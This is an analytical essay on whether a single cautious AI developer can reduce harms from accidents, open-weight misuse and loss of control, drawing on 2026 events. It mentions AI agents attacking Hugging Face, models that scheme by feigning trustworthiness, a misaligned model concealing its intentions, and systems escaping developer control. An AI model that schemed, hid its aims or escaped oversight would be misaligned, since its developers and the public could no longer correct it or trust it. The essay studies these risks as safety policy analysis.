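The essay calls its second premise perhaps its weakest. It notes that, besides the usual time and expense, a failed test can mean retraining and a cautious company may turn down profitable work. After a dispute with the US Defense Department, Anthropic was officially designated a supply-chain risk, which stops federal contractors from using its products.

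RLHF, the obvious counterexample, spread because it sold well: it cost little and people liked the results. The essay is mainly about practices that don't sell well. Because RLHF made models more useful, its spread can't show what happens to a company that adopts ten safeguards that don't.

Anthropic's record is more relevant. The company has a reputation for caution, and its revenue grew very fast in 2026. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 took first place on Epoch's index in June, the first Anthropic model to lead it since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Fable beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, which is too little to show that it was better, but even a tie counts against the claim that cautious companies fall behind.

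However, the whole industry was growing. Bengio and colleagues report that revenue from leading models rose by more than 400% in a year, so Anthropic could have grown quickly despite its caution. Anthropic also became less strict during this period. Four months before Fable took the lead, it dropped its pledge to pause. Isolating the effect of caution would require comparing two companies with similar staff, money and hardware that differed only in how careful they were.

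Carelessness can also delay a developer, as OpenAI's pauses after the attack on Hugging Face showed. The essay addresses this objection too, arguing that a capable and misaligned model might hide its intentions until it was too late for a developer to learn from the failure. That may be true of future models, but so far accidents have been visible and expensive.

The evidence is enough to reject the strong version of the premise, that any extra caution makes a developer lose the race. It doesn't rule out that a larger sacrifice, such as giving up a more efficient architecture, would make a developer lose. The essay acknowledges that the top companies have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety, but argues that nobody should expect this to last.

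### Which harms one adopter reduces

A single developer can do the most about accidents inside its own systems. OpenAI could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face without help from other developers by containing its agents properly, and nothing its rivals did would have weakened that protection.

Misuse of open-weight models is at the other extreme. It is a weakest-link problem because users can remove these models' guardrails, so the value of a leading developer's refusals depends on how far behind the open models are. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the gap in hacking ability was closing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, on hacking tasks and found that it performed about as well as Anthropic's best models from four to seven months earlier.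 For previous open models, the gap had been six to ten months.

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months. Epoch also reports an experiment on Firefox security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

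A careful leader can use those months to help defenders, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, but it can't extend them by being more careful with its own model. Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks people overstate this benefit, because hospitals can't change tactics in a week the way a criminal gang can. The developers who most need to adopt safeguards for open models are the ones who make them. According to Bengio and colleagues, careful filtering of the training data is the safeguard that users find hardest to remove, and only the company that trains the model can do it.

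Loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people can't stop it, lies between these cases. The leader's precautions cover nearly all the risk until a second developer has a model capable of this, and after that they cover only the leader's share. A system that escaped from the second developer could harm the leader's customers as easily as anyone. One adopter is then enough only if it has used its head start to build defences that work against other companies' systems, or to persuade those companies to take the same precautions.

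### Would public proof of danger move everyone?

One reply is that nobody will have to persuade the developers one at a time. Suppose an experiment showed that the usual training methods produce models that scheme, meaning that they pretend to be trustworthy while pursuing other aims. Engineers, executives, investors and regulators everywhere would find out in the same week. As in the earlier example with ten developers, shared evidence would make it much more likely that all the developers accept a practice.

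People who expect this often compare it with the start of the Covid pandemic. In February 2020 most governments were paying little attention, and a few weeks later much of the world was in lockdown. They think boards and governments would similarly block the release of a system that many experts thought might kill large numbers of people. Being able to show that a model was safe would then become a commercial advantage, so even a company that cared only about winning would invest in it.

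The summer of 2026 provided a partial test. The pauses, the endorsements of a slower pace and the White House accord all came within three months of the attack on Hugging Face, much faster than years of argument had brought change. Almost everyone changed a little in response, but the companies never agreed on a common slowdown, and most of the accord's signatories had still not announced embedded evaluators by December.

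Clearer evidence might be more persuasive, but researchers can argue for a long time about whether a model schemed or merely followed a badly written instruction. Evidence that a model is dangerous is also often evidence that it is capable. A rival that reads about agents breaking into a company may decide to improve its security, but may also conclude that it needs better agents.

Someone also has to find the evidence of danger, and the most worrying behaviour will probably appear first in models that only their developer can study. METR's study of Anthropic's research, for example, depended on data about unreleased models. So even if proof of danger would persuade the whole field, there is good reason to start by persuading one leading developer to look for that proof and publish the results.
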